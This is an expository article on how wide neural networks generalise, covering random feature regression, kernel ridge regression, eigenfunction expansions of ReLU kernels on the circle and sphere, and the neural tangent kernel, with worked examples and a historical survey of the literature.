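# Random features, the neural tangent kernel, and eigenfunction analysis of how wide neural networks generalise

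## Wide networks, kernels and random features

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

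Networks in practical use often have far more weights than training examples, yet they still do well on new inputs, which older statistical theory gave no reason to expect. A better theory is hard to derive from the network directly because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. Very wide networks are easier to analyse. If the hidden weights stay at or near their random starting values, the network behaves as a linear model on a fixed set of features, and linear models are well understood. Averaging over the random weights then gives a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel can be expanded in eigenfunctions (the Mercer expansion), whose eigenvalues determine which parts of a task the model fits first. Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to networks used in practice.

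### The regression problem

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, use a standard version of the problem. There are n training inputs x_1, …, x_n, each a list of d numbers, and they come independently from one probability distribution. A target function f⋆ gives the right answer at every input. The learner never sees f⋆, only the labels y_i = f⋆(x_i) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². From these n pairs the learner has to produce a function f, and two numbers measure how good it is:

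train error = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²

test error = E_x[(f(x) − f⋆(x))²] + σ²

The test error is the average squared error on a new input with a new noisy label. It is at least σ², because even f⋆ differs from the label by the noise. The training error can be zero, because a flexible enough f can fit every label exactly, including the noise. Classification can be treated in roughly the same way by giving the classes numerical labels such as +1 and −1.

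### Freezing the first layer

The simplest network with a hidden layer is the two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j h(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to k.

Here k is the width. Neuron j has a vector w_j of d input weights. It computes the dot product w_j·x and applies the activation function h to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, h(t) = max(0, t), which sets negative numbers to zero. The output weight a_j scales neuron j's contribution to the total. The factor 1/√k keeps the output from growing with the width, because a sum of k independent random terms with mean zero has a typical size proportional to √k.

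All the difficulty sits in the w_j, which act from inside h. So draw them at random, once, from a Gaussian distribution say, and never touch them again. What remains is a linear model whose inputs are the k numbers h(w_1·x), …, h(w_k·x), the random features. Random feature regression fits the output weights by minimising

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + δ Σ_j a_j²

where the ridge parameter δ ≥ 0 penalises large weights. For a network trained this way the linear description is exact. As the review *Deep learning* (2021) notes, a network is already linear in its second-layer weights, so it coincides with its own linearisation. The price is that the features can't adapt to the task.

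### Why only the kernel matters

Collect the features of the training inputs in an n-by-k table, the feature matrix Ψ, with h(w_j·x_i) in row i and column j. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the output weights:

a = (1/√k) (ΨᵀΨ/k + δI_k)⁻¹ Ψᵀ y

This is a k-by-k system, one equation per neuron. One line of algebra turns it into an n-by-n system. The identity

(ΨᵀΨ/k + δI_k) Ψᵀ = Ψᵀ (ΨΨᵀ/k + δI_n)

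holds because both sides multiply out to ΨᵀΨΨᵀ/k + δΨᵀ. Moving the inverses across (for δ > 0) gives a = (1/√k) Ψᵀ (ΨΨᵀ/k + δI_n)⁻¹ y, and putting this back into the network gives

f(x) = Σ_i c_i K̂(x, x_i), with c = (K̂ + δI_n)⁻¹ y,

where

K̂(x, x') = (1/k) Σ_j h(w_j·x) h(w_j·x')

and K̂ without arguments stands for the n-by-n matrix of the values K̂(x_i, x_j). The individual neurons have dropped out. They enter the prediction only through K̂, the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, and two sets of features with the same inner products give the same predictions everywhere.

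Now let k grow. Each term h(w_j·x) h(w_j·x') is an independent draw of the same random quantity, so by the law of large numbers their average settles on the expected value:

K(x, x') = E_w[h(w·x) h(w·x')]

The typical error shrinks like 1/√k. The limit K depends only on the activation function and the distribution of the weights, not on the particular weights drawn. The matrix K̂ has rank at most k, so a model with fewer neurons than samples can't in general fit all its labels exactly. This bound on the rank doesn't apply to K.

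For many activations the expectation has a closed form. For the ReLU with standard Gaussian weights, Rosasco, in *Random Features, NTK & RKHS*, a set of lecture slides, gives

K(x, x') = (‖x‖‖x'‖ / 2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

with θ the angle between the two inputs. Two inputs that point the same way score ‖x‖‖x'‖/2. Two that point in opposite directions score zero, because no ReLU neuron (without an added constant) is active on both. Some texts print 1/π in place of 1/2π, among them a survey by Liu, Huang and colleagues, *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, which scales the network by √(2/k).

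### Kernel ridge regression

Replacing K̂ by its limit K gives kernel ridge regression, which is what random feature regression becomes at infinite width:

f(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i), with c = (K + δI_n)⁻¹ y

The prediction at a new input x is the sum of the similarity scores K(x, x_i) over all training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient c_i. The coefficients are computed from the labels using an inverse matrix, which corrects for the overcounting of crowded regions in a plain similarity-weighted sum of labels. For example, if the training set consists of the same input twice, with labels y_1 and y_2, and K equals 1 there, the prediction at that input is (y_1 + y_2)/(2 + δ). When δ is near zero, this is close to the average of the two labels, whereas the uncorrected sum would be y_1 + y_2. A larger δ pulls the prediction towards zero and makes it depend less on any single label.

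The formula can also be read as the solution to a minimisation problem. Every kernel defines a norm on functions, and for a network with fixed features this norm is the size of the smallest output weights that produce the function. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error on the training labels plus δ times the squared norm. As δ goes to zero, the model interpolates, meaning it passes exactly through every label (provided the matrix K is invertible), and of the infinitely many functions that do so, it selects the one with the smallest norm.

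These results also hold when the features are not first-layer neurons. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that ridge regression on any feature map is kernel ridge regression, with the inner product of the features as the kernel. If the features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights, the same formula holds with the neural tangent kernel in place of K.

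### Infinite networks in the 1990s, fast kernels in 2007

In 1994 Radford Neal, a Bayesian at the University of Toronto, took the limit of infinite width to find out what a random choice of weights implies about the function that the network computes. When all the weights are random, the output at a given x is a sum of k independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as k grows, and the outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian. In this limit the network is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions fully determined by its mean and covariance. If the a_j have variance 1, the covariance is exactly K(x, x').

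Neal had proved that the limit exists but had not computed the covariance. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), computed it for two kinds of hidden unit, one S-shaped and one Gaussian. For S-shaped units and large inputs, the covariance is close to 1 − 2θ/π, which runs from 1 for inputs in the same direction to −1 for inputs in opposite directions. Williams's formula for the mean prediction after seeing data is the kernel ridge formula with the noise variance in place of δ. Computing it takes on the order of n³ steps however wide the network, whereas the alternative was a long random simulation over the weights of a finite network. Williams therefore remarked that "it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than finite ones". In a small test with a single input, finite networks typically needed hundreds of hidden units to match the infinite one, though ten were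 sometimes enough.

The paper also records the worry at the time that an infinite network trained by maximum likelihood would overfit and generalise poorly. Neal and Williams thought they would avoid this because they averaged over the weights instead of optimising them.

Over the following decade kernel methods did well, mostly as support vector machines, but they scaled poorly to large datasets. Exact kernel ridge regression on n training examples needs memory for n² numbers and time that grows as n³ (Liu and colleagues). Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), reversed the argument above. They started from a chosen kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2), found random features whose average product equals it, and fitted a linear model on k of those features. For the Gaussian kernel the features are √2 cos(w·x + b), with Gaussian w and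 a random shift b. Fitting this model takes time that grows as nk² and memory that grows as nk, far less than the exact method needs when k is much smaller than n.

On a census dataset of 18,000 examples, 500 of these cosine-type features reached 5% error in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for a standard support vector machine. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, 5,000 features gave 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact method. A different kind of random feature, which sorts inputs into randomly placed bins, matched that 2.2% in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to the task, which depends more on memorising local detail than on smooth interpolation. Balcan, Blum and Vempala had published a related idea in 2006, and the review *Deep learning* credits both their paper and Rahimi and Recht's. In 2009 Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul derived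 the family of kernels that includes the ReLU kernel above. At that time, people still valued random features as a faster substitute for a kernel.

### Kernels as models of networks

The interest changed direction because of a puzzle about deep learning. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between train and test error when the class of functions the learner can reach has limited capacity, roughly when it can't fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks meet this condition, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Without explicit regularisation, a network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still reached 100% on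 the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is chance.

So these networks have enough capacity to memorise the whole dataset, and any bound that depends on capacity alone gives the same useless value for the run that generalised and the run that didn't. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, add a short argument that doesn't need the experiment. If the labels are noisy and the model fits them perfectly, the train error is zero and the test error is at least the noise level. In the regression problem above, the gap between the two errors is then at least σ² however much data there is, so no theorem that guarantees a small gap can apply. The classical theorems remain true, but interpolating models don't meet their conditions.

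Zhang and colleagues also noticed that interpolating models can generalise well without depth. Kernel regression with no ridge penalty, which interpolates by construction, had 1.2% test error on the MNIST handwritten digits, and adding a penalty didn't help. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had 46% error. Passing the images first through a convolutional layer of 32,000 random, untrained filters cut this to 17%, and the result is effectively a random feature model. A different preprocessing of MNIST halved the error while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, which counts against the obvious explanation that these models generalise because they prefer solutions with small norm. Ten years on, Sterkenburg and colleagues still know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual interpolating model, measured by norm or anything similar, to good generalisation.

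In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) systematically tested kernel machines on six real and two synthetic datasets. Machines that fitted their training data exactly did well on test data, even when many of the labels were corrupted. Fitting random labels took about twice as long as fitting real ones with the Laplacian kernel, which is not smooth, and about three times as long with ReLU networks. Random labels were much harder to fit with the smooth Gaussian kernel, yet its test performance was nearly the same as the Laplacian kernel's. Belkin and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends more on the structure of the kernel than on the optimisation, and that theorists had little hope of explaining deep networks until they could explain these kernel results.

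That argument supports starting with kernels, but it doesn't establish that deep networks generalise for the same reason kernels do. Belkin's later survey, *Fit without fear* (2021), leaves open whether the kernel view can give a conclusive account of neural networks. The argument did change how theorists used random features. Rahimi and Recht had wanted k far below n to save time. Theorists now took k above n to study why overparameterised models generalise, and treated the frozen network as the simplest such model. Varying k in this model also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises as the width approaches n and then falls again. The frozen-feature model remains in use, for instance in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026).

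Interpolation isn't always harmless, though. Simon and colleagues point out that if f⋆ is zero everywhere and the labels are pure noise, any fitting makes the test error worse. Explaining why a kernel generalises therefore requires looking at the target as well as the kernel, in particular how much of the target lies along the functions that the kernel fits easily.

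## How an average over random weights becomes an eigenfunction expansion

A kernel fits some functions much more easily than others. When the kernel is an average over random neurons, we can tell these functions apart exactly by writing one random neuron as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions with random coefficients. Each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the corresponding coefficient.

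### The infinite network as an operator

Let g(w, x) be the output of a neuron with input weights w on the input x. In the two-layer network, g(w, x) = h(w·x), but the general argument doesn't need that form. E_w is the average over the distribution of the random weights, and E_x is the average over the distribution of the data.

In an infinitely wide network the list of output weights becomes a function a(w), the output weight of the neuron whose input weights are w. To see this, set a_j = a(w_j)/√k in the finite network. Its output is then (1/k) Σ_j a(w_j) g(w_j, x), and as k grows this tends to

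(Ta)(x) = E_w[a(w) g(w, x)]

T is a linear operator that turns a function of the weights into a function of the inputs. Its adjoint T* goes the other way:

(T*u)(w) = E_x[u(x) g(w, x)]

This is the correlation, over the data, between the function u and the neuron with weights w. Applying T* and then T gives

(TT*u)(x) = E_w[g(w, x) E_x'[u(x') g(w, x')]] = E_x'[K(x, x') u(x')]

because swapping the two averages leaves E_w[g(w, x) g(w, x')], which is K(x, x'). So TT* averages a function against the kernel, and the kernel's eigenfunctions are the functions φ that satisfy E_x'[K(x, x') φ(x')] = λφ(x).

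The feature matrix Ψ is a sampled version of T. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which expresses it as a sum of matrices, each the product of one column and one row. T also has one if E_w E_x[g(w, x)²] is finite. For ReLU neurons, this holds when the weights and the inputs have finite variance.

### Expanding a single neuron

The operator TT* is symmetric, and it is positive semidefinite because E_x[u·TT*u] = E_w[(T*u)²] ≥ 0. Given the finite mean square, the spectral theorem therefore applies, extending the diagonalisation of symmetric matrices to infinite dimensions. It gives eigenfunctions φ_1, φ_2, … with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal over the data, meaning E_x[φ_i φ_j] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, and every function with finite mean square is a weighted sum of them, possibly an infinite one.

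For each positive eigenvalue, define a matching function of the weights:

ζ_i(w) = (1/√λ_i) E_x[φ_i(x) g(w, x)]

These are orthonormal as well, this time over the weights, since E_w[ζ_i ζ_j] = E_x[φ_i·TT*φ_j]/√(λ_i λ_j).

Now hold w fixed and treat g(w, x) as a function of x. Its coefficient along φ_i is E_x[φ_i(x) g(w, x)], and by definition that is √λ_i ζ_i(w). Hence

g(w, x) = Σ_i √λ_i ζ_i(w) φ_i(x)

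Eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero drop out, because the mean square of their coefficient over random neurons is the eigenvalue itself. Multiplying the expansion at x by the expansion at x' and averaging over w removes every cross term, which leaves

K(x, x') = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x')

Simon and colleagues use the decomposition in this form. It also implies that the sum of the eigenvalues, Σ_i λ_i, is E_w E_x[g(w, x)²], the mean square output of a random neuron, which equals the average of K(x, x) over the data.

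The kernel retains λ_i and φ_i but not ζ_i, so different neurons can share a kernel. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, show how to construct them. If h is expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution, with coefficients b_0, b_1, and so on, then for Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, K(x, x') = Σ_ℓ b_ℓ² (x·x')^ℓ. Flipping the sign of any b_ℓ therefore changes the neuron but not the kernel. Networks built from two such neurons can differ only at finite width, where the particular values ζ_i(w_j) matter.

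### Why large eigenvalues mean easy functions

The eigenvalues give an explicit formula for the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. Since Tζ_i = √λ_i φ_i, the smallest output weights that produce f = Σ_i c_i φ_i are a(w) = Σ_i (c_i/√λ_i) ζ_i(w). The squared norm of f is therefore Σ_i c_i²/λ_i, as Bach (2015) shows in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*. In particular, φ_i has squared norm 1/λ_i.

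Suppose the data are so plentiful that averages over the training set match averages over the distribution. Writing v_i for the target's coefficients, ridge regression then minimises

Σ_i (c_i − v_i)² + (δ/n) Σ_i c_i²/λ_i

and the solution is c_i = v_i λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n). The model keeps nearly all of the target along eigenfunctions with λ_i far above δ/n and almost none of it along those far below. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, use this as the rough picture and then prove, under conditions on the kernel, that with limited data the same formula holds with a larger ridge.

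### What Mercer's theorem adds

The expansion of K above came from an average over neurons. James Mercer proved in 1909 that a kernel has such an expansion even if nobody has written it as an average, and he proved a stronger kind of convergence. K must be symmetric, continuous and positive semidefinite. The last condition means that Σ_ij c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0 for any finite set of points and any numbers c_i. In the usual version of the theorem, the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded region, and the data distribution gives some probability to every open part of it. Then the eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues are continuous, and the sum converges uniformly, which means that the largest error over all pairs x and x' shrinks to zero.

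Random feature kernels are positive semidefinite because Σ_ij c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) equals E_w[(Σ_i c_i g(w, x_i))²]. The theorem is still needed for its stronger form of convergence. The decomposition of T gives convergence only in mean square, so the partial sums are close to K for most pairs of inputs. Pairs with x = x' can have probability zero, in which case mean-square convergence implies nothing about them, yet they form the diagonal of the matrix that ridge regression inverts. The usual version of the theorem doesn't cover Gaussian inputs, because they are unbounded, but extensions do when the average of K(x, x) is finite.

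The theorem guarantees that the eigenfunctions exist but gives no method for finding them. Bach notes that computing them is typically impossible except for special pairs of kernel and distribution. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) lists the exactly solved cases relevant to machine learning. They include kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs when the data are uniform on a torus, kernels unchanged by rotation on the sphere or on products of spheres, and the Gaussian kernel with Gaussian data.

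### The eigenfunctions depend on the data

The eigenfunctions of a kernel K, such as the ReLU kernel, depend on the data distribution because the average that defines them is taken over that distribution.

For the linear kernel K(x, x') = x·x' and data with mean zero, the eigenfunctions are the principal components, up to scaling. If u is a principal direction with variance γ, then E_x'[(x·x')(u·x')] = γ(u·x), so u·x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue γ. Rotating the data therefore rotates the eigenfunctions, although the kernel doesn't change.

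Karkada and colleagues propose extending this rule to nonlinear kernels. With Gaussian data and a kernel that depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product, the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components. To get an eigenvalue, raise each component's variance to the degree of its polynomial, multiply these powers together, and multiply the result by a constant set by the kernel and the total degree. If one direction has a tenth of the variance of another, its linear eigenvalue is ten times smaller and its quadratic eigenvalue a hundred times smaller. They prove the rule for Gaussian data in two limiting cases of the kernel and find it a good approximation for several image datasets.

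If a new data distribution's density is at most c times the old one's everywhere, then for every k the kth largest eigenvalue grows by at most a factor of c (Bach).

### A worked example: ReLU neurons on the circle

Let the inputs lie on the unit circle, with x at angle θ, and the weights on the same circle, with w at angle ω, both uniformly distributed. The dot product is cos(θ − ω), so a ReLU neuron without a bias term (an added constant) is

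g = max(0, cos(θ − ω))

A function of a difference of angles has a Fourier series, so the work is to find the coefficients. Let s_m be the average over the circle of max(0, cos t) cos(mt). The first factor vanishes on half of the circle, and the product cos t cos(mt) equals half of cos((m+1)t) + cos((m−1)t). Integrating from −π/2 to π/2 gives

s_m = −cos(mπ/2) / (π(m² − 1)) for m ≠ 1, and s_1 = 1/4

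The series is therefore

max(0, cos t) = 1/π + (1/2) cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t − (2/15π) cos 4t + …

Now put t = θ − ω and use cos m(θ − ω) = cos mθ cos mω + sin mθ sin mω. Every term splits into a function of the input times a function of the weight, which is what the decomposition of T requires. The functions √2 cos mθ and √2 sin mθ have mean square 1 and are orthogonal, so they are the eigenfunctions, together with the constant 1. The singular value at frequency m is the absolute value of s_m, and a negative s_m only flips the sign of ζ. The eigenvalue is s_m²:

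| Frequency m | Eigenfunctions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/π² ≈ 0.101 | 40.5% |
| 1 | √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 50% |
| 2 | √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ | 1/(9π²) ≈ 0.0113 | 9.0% |
| 3 | √2 cos 3θ, √2 sin 3θ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | √2 cos 4θ, √2 sin 4θ | 1/(225π²) ≈ 0.00045 | 0.36% |

For even m ≥ 2 the eigenvalue is 1/(π²(m² − 1)²), and for odd m above 1 it is zero. The eigenvalues should sum to the mean square of a neuron's output, which is half the average of cos², or 1/4. The constant and the two functions of frequency 1 contribute 0.2263, frequency 2 brings the sum to 0.2488, frequency 4 brings it to 0.2497, and the remaining terms make up the rest.

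The kernel is K = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/4π, where t is the angle between the two inputs. This is half the formula for Gaussian weights, because a ReLU neuron's output scales with the length of w and a two-dimensional Gaussian vector has mean squared length 2. Gaussian weights would double every eigenvalue without changing the eigenfunctions. Francis Bach's *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) contains the same Fourier coefficients, and also those for step functions and powers of the ReLU.

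### A target that the network can't learn

The zeros arise because the ReLU is max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. On the circle, t is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. The t/2 part therefore has frequency 1, and the |t|/2 part has only even frequencies because |cos θ| repeats after half a turn. Any sum of ReLU neurons without bias, finite or infinite, is thus a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at x and −x.

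Suppose the target is cos 3θ, which has mean square 1/2. Every function f that the network can produce is uncorrelated with it, so E[(f − cos 3θ)²] = 1/2 + E[f²]. However much data or however many neurons it has, the best the network can do is predict zero everywhere, and any fitting makes the test error worse.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in a figure in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. They froze 2,000 random ReLU neurons and fitted the output weights to 51 points on cos 3θ. The network passed through all 51 points but was badly wrong between them. If the points are evenly spaced, this can happen because cos 3θ takes the same values at those points as cos 48θ and cos 54θ. Those frequencies are even, so the network can use them to fit the sample with fast oscillations. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore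 no evidence that the network can represent the target.

Adding a bias term fixes this problem. For a neuron max(0, cos(θ − ω) + b) with b between −1 and 1, the same integral gives a coefficient at frequency 3 of −b(1 − b²)^(3/2)/(3π), which is zero only at b = 0. If b is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, the eigenvalue of cos 3θ is about 0.0012, which is larger than the eigenvalue of cos 4θ without a bias. The bias has to take non-zero values because training does not change it in a random feature model. Basri and colleagues show that a bias starting at zero is enough when the hidden layer is also trained.

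This works because of the data distribution. A bias is equivalent to one more input coordinate with a constant value, as noted in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021). The extended inputs (x, 1) all lie on one side of the origin, so no input has its opposite in the data, and the constraint that f agree at opposite points no longer restricts f on the data. Restricting the original inputs to half of the circle would also work. On a half circle, some function of even frequencies equals cos 3θ at every input, and the same bias-free kernel has no zero eigenvalues.

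### The sphere in d dimensions

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and the weights are Gaussian. Rotating the inputs and weights together leaves both distributions and every dot product unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the analogue on the sphere of sines and cosines. A spherical harmonic of degree ℓ is a polynomial whose terms all have degree ℓ and whose second derivatives sum to zero, restricted to the sphere. Degree 0 is the constant, degree 1 consists of the coordinates x_1, …, x_d, and degree 2 includes products such as x_1 x_2 and differences such as x_1² − x_2². On the circle, the degree is the frequency of the sine or cosine.

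All harmonics of one degree share an eigenvalue. For weights of length 1 it follows from the Funk–Hecke formula:

√λ_ℓ = |E_t[h(t) P_ℓ(t)]|

Here t is the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one, and P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ in d dimensions, scaled so that P_ℓ(1) = 1. In two dimensions P_m(cos θ) = cos mθ, and the formula reduces to s_m. For a ReLU, using Gaussian weights instead of random unit vectors multiplies every eigenvalue by d.

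What changes with dimension is the number of functions. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! harmonics of degree ℓ when d is large, and the total of all the eigenvalues stays fixed, so a single eigenvalue of degree ℓ can't be much larger than ℓ!/d^ℓ. Mei and colleagues show that for typical activations it is of order d^−ℓ. The spectrum consists of groups, each containing roughly d times as many functions as the group before, with eigenvalues roughly d times smaller. With ReLU neurons and d = 50, the groups are:

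| Degree | Number of functions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,274 | 0.000062 | 16% |
| 3 | 22,050 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 291,550 | 0.000000022 | 1.3% |

The shares are fairly close to those on the circle, and the linear functions again have exactly half. But the degree 2 share is now spread over 1,274 functions, so each is hard to learn even though their total share is not small. The odd degrees above 1 have zero share for the same reason as before. Mei and colleagues avoid these zeros by using the shifted ReLU max(0, t − c), for a typical non-zero c. They find the same grouping by degree for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, where the eigenfunctions of degree ℓ are the products of ℓ different coordinates.

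### How the smoothness of the activation sets the decay

On the circle, the link between smoothness and decay comes from Fourier series. Each integration by parts gains a factor of 1/m in the coefficient, and this can be repeated until a derivative of h(cos t) jumps. A step function itself jumps, so its coefficients fall like 1/m and its eigenvalues like 1/m². The ReLU jumps in its first derivative, so its eigenvalues fall like 1/m⁴, and those of the squared ReLU fall like 1/m⁶. If no derivative of the activation jumps, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of 1/m. At m = 8 the ReLU eigenvalue is about 0.000026, whereas for h(t) = e^t it is about 10⁻¹⁴. A network of exponential neurons can produce that frequency, but only with enormous output weights.

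The extreme case is a polynomial h of degree q. Its eigenvalues are zero above degree q, so the network can produce only polynomials of degree at most q, however many neurons it has. For a broad class of neurons with biases, Tian (2025), in *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation*, shows that polynomial responses give a finite-dimensional space of functions, while non-polynomial ones can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the weights and biases range widely enough.

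Bietti and Bach prove a general version of the decay law for the sphere. The decay rate depends on how smooth the kernel is, as a function of u = x·x', at u = 1 and u = −1, where the inputs coincide or are opposite. If the first non-smooth term there is proportional to the distance from the endpoint raised to a power ν, the eigenvalues fall like ℓ^(−d−2ν+1). The ReLU random feature kernel has ν = 3/2, which gives ℓ^(−d−2), in agreement with 1/m⁴ on the circle. The step function's random feature kernel and the ReLU network's tangent kernel both give ℓ^(−d). If the kernel is infinitely differentiable everywhere, the eigenvalues decay faster than any polynomial.

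These rates determine how smooth a target must be to have a finite norm. *Mind the spikes* (2023) states that eigenvalues decay like ℓ^(−2s) if and only if the functions of finite norm are those with s square-integrable derivatives (a Sobolev space). For a ReLU kernel with its odd degrees restored, s = d/2 + 1, so in 50 dimensions a target needs 26 such derivatives. A target with a sharp edge has an infinite norm. The network can still approximate it, but the norm of the approximation grows without limit as the error shrinks. Whether fast decay helps depends on the target, and Bietti and Bach suggest that it does when the target is smooth.

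The power law also says little about high-dimensional data. The closed form in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* implies that, for ReLU neurons and even ℓ,

λ_(ℓ+2)/λ_ℓ = ((ℓ − 1)/(ℓ + d + 1))²

When ℓ is much larger than d, this ratio is close to 1 and the eigenvalues follow the power law. When ℓ is small compared with d, the ratio is tiny and the eigenvalues fall into the widely separated groups in the table. With d = 50, each step cuts the eigenvalue by more than half until ℓ passes 120, and degree 4 alone has more functions than most datasets have examples. So the smoothness of h determines the behaviour in a few dimensions with a lot of data. In high dimensions, the first few Hermite coefficients of h matter more, because they determine each low degree's share of the total.

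Adding layers of random, untrained ReLU neurons doesn't change how fast the eigenvalues decay. Bietti and Bach prove that with three or more layers they still fall like ℓ^(−d−2), for both odd and even degrees, and that depth only increases the constant in front. With step functions instead of ReLUs, each extra layer slows the eigenvalue decay. In their test of ReLU kernels on the MNIST digits, kernel ridge regression with 50,000 training examples reached 98.60% accuracy with two layers and between 98.65% and 98.67% with three to five.

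## When training every layer leaves the kernel fixed

Training the hidden weights of a ReLU network changes how fast its kernel's eigenvalues decay, whereas adding random layers does not. Training them also makes the network nonlinear in its weights, so ridge regression on fixed features no longer describes it exactly. But if the network is wide and its output is scaled by 1/√k, the hidden weights move so little that training is still regression with a fixed kernel. That kernel is larger than the random feature kernel, and its eigenvalues decay more slowly.

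### Gradients as features

The two-layer network has k output weights a_j and k vectors w_j, which makes k(d + 1) numbers in all. Close to the starting values, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_j (∂f/∂a_j) Δa_j + Σ_j (∂f/∂w_j)·Δw_j

where f_0 is the network's function before training and Δ marks a change since then. The derivatives at the starting weights are

∂f/∂a_j = (1/√k) h(w_j·x)

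∂f/∂w_j = (1/√k) a_j h'(w_j·x) x

For a ReLU, h' is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The expansion is linear in the changes, so it is a linear model with k(d + 1) fixed features, namely the derivatives. Its kernel is the inner product of the derivatives at two inputs:

K̂_NTK(x, x') = (1/k) Σ_j h(w_j·x) h(w_j·x') + (x·x') (1/k) Σ_j a_j² h'(w_j·x) h'(w_j·x')

Both sums are averages over independent neurons. If each a_j starts independent of w_j, then as k grows they settle on

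K_NTK(x, x') = E[h(w·x) h(w·x')] + E[a²] (x·x') E[h'(w·x) h'(w·x')]

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler defined for networks of any depth in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The output weights contribute the random feature kernel K, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. If all the a_j start at zero, then at first the hidden weights have no gradient and the two kernels are equal.

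For a ReLU, E[h'(w·x) h'(w·x')] is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs, which is (π − θ)/2π for inputs at angle θ. In deeper networks, each new layer multiplies the previous tangent kernel by the average of h'(u)h'(v) and adds the average of h(u)h(v), where u and v are the Gaussian inputs that a neuron in that layer receives for x and x'.

### Training one eigenfunction at a time

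Take half the train error, (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)², as the loss, and let every weight move at a speed of −η times its derivative of the loss, where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x then changes at the speed

df(x)/dt = −(η/n) Σ_i K̂_NTK(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

So an error at the training input x_i moves the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between them. This equation holds at any width, as long as the kernel uses the current weights. In the linearised model the kernel never changes, so the equation can be solved.

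Suppose again that the data are so plentiful that averages over the training set match averages over the distribution. The error e = f − f⋆ then obeys de/dt = −η E_x'[K_NTK(x, x') e(x')]. Expanding e in the eigenfunctions of K_NTK separates this into one equation for each coefficient, and the solution is

e_i(t) = e_i(0) exp(−ηλ_i t)

The error along φ_i falls to 1% of its starting value at time 4.6/(ηλ_i). If the eigenvalue is a tenth as large, this takes ten times as long, so the network first learns the parts of the target along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

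Training on n examples replaces the eigenfunctions with the eigenvectors of K_NTK/n, an n-by-n matrix that has at most n of them. Its large eigenvalues are close to the λ_i when n is large. The small ones can be quite different, because the matrix depends only on the eigenfunctions' values at the training points.

Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early. Starting from f_0 = 0, the model has learned the fraction 1 − exp(−ηλ_i t) of the target along φ_i by time t, whereas ridge regression keeps λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n). Stopping at ηt = n/δ therefore puts the eigenvalue threshold for learning a direction in about the same place as a ridge of δ. At λ_i = δ/n, early stopping keeps 63% and the ridge keeps 50%. Directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, so early stopping can fit most of the signal and little of the noise, but only if the target lies mostly along directions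 with large eigenvalues.

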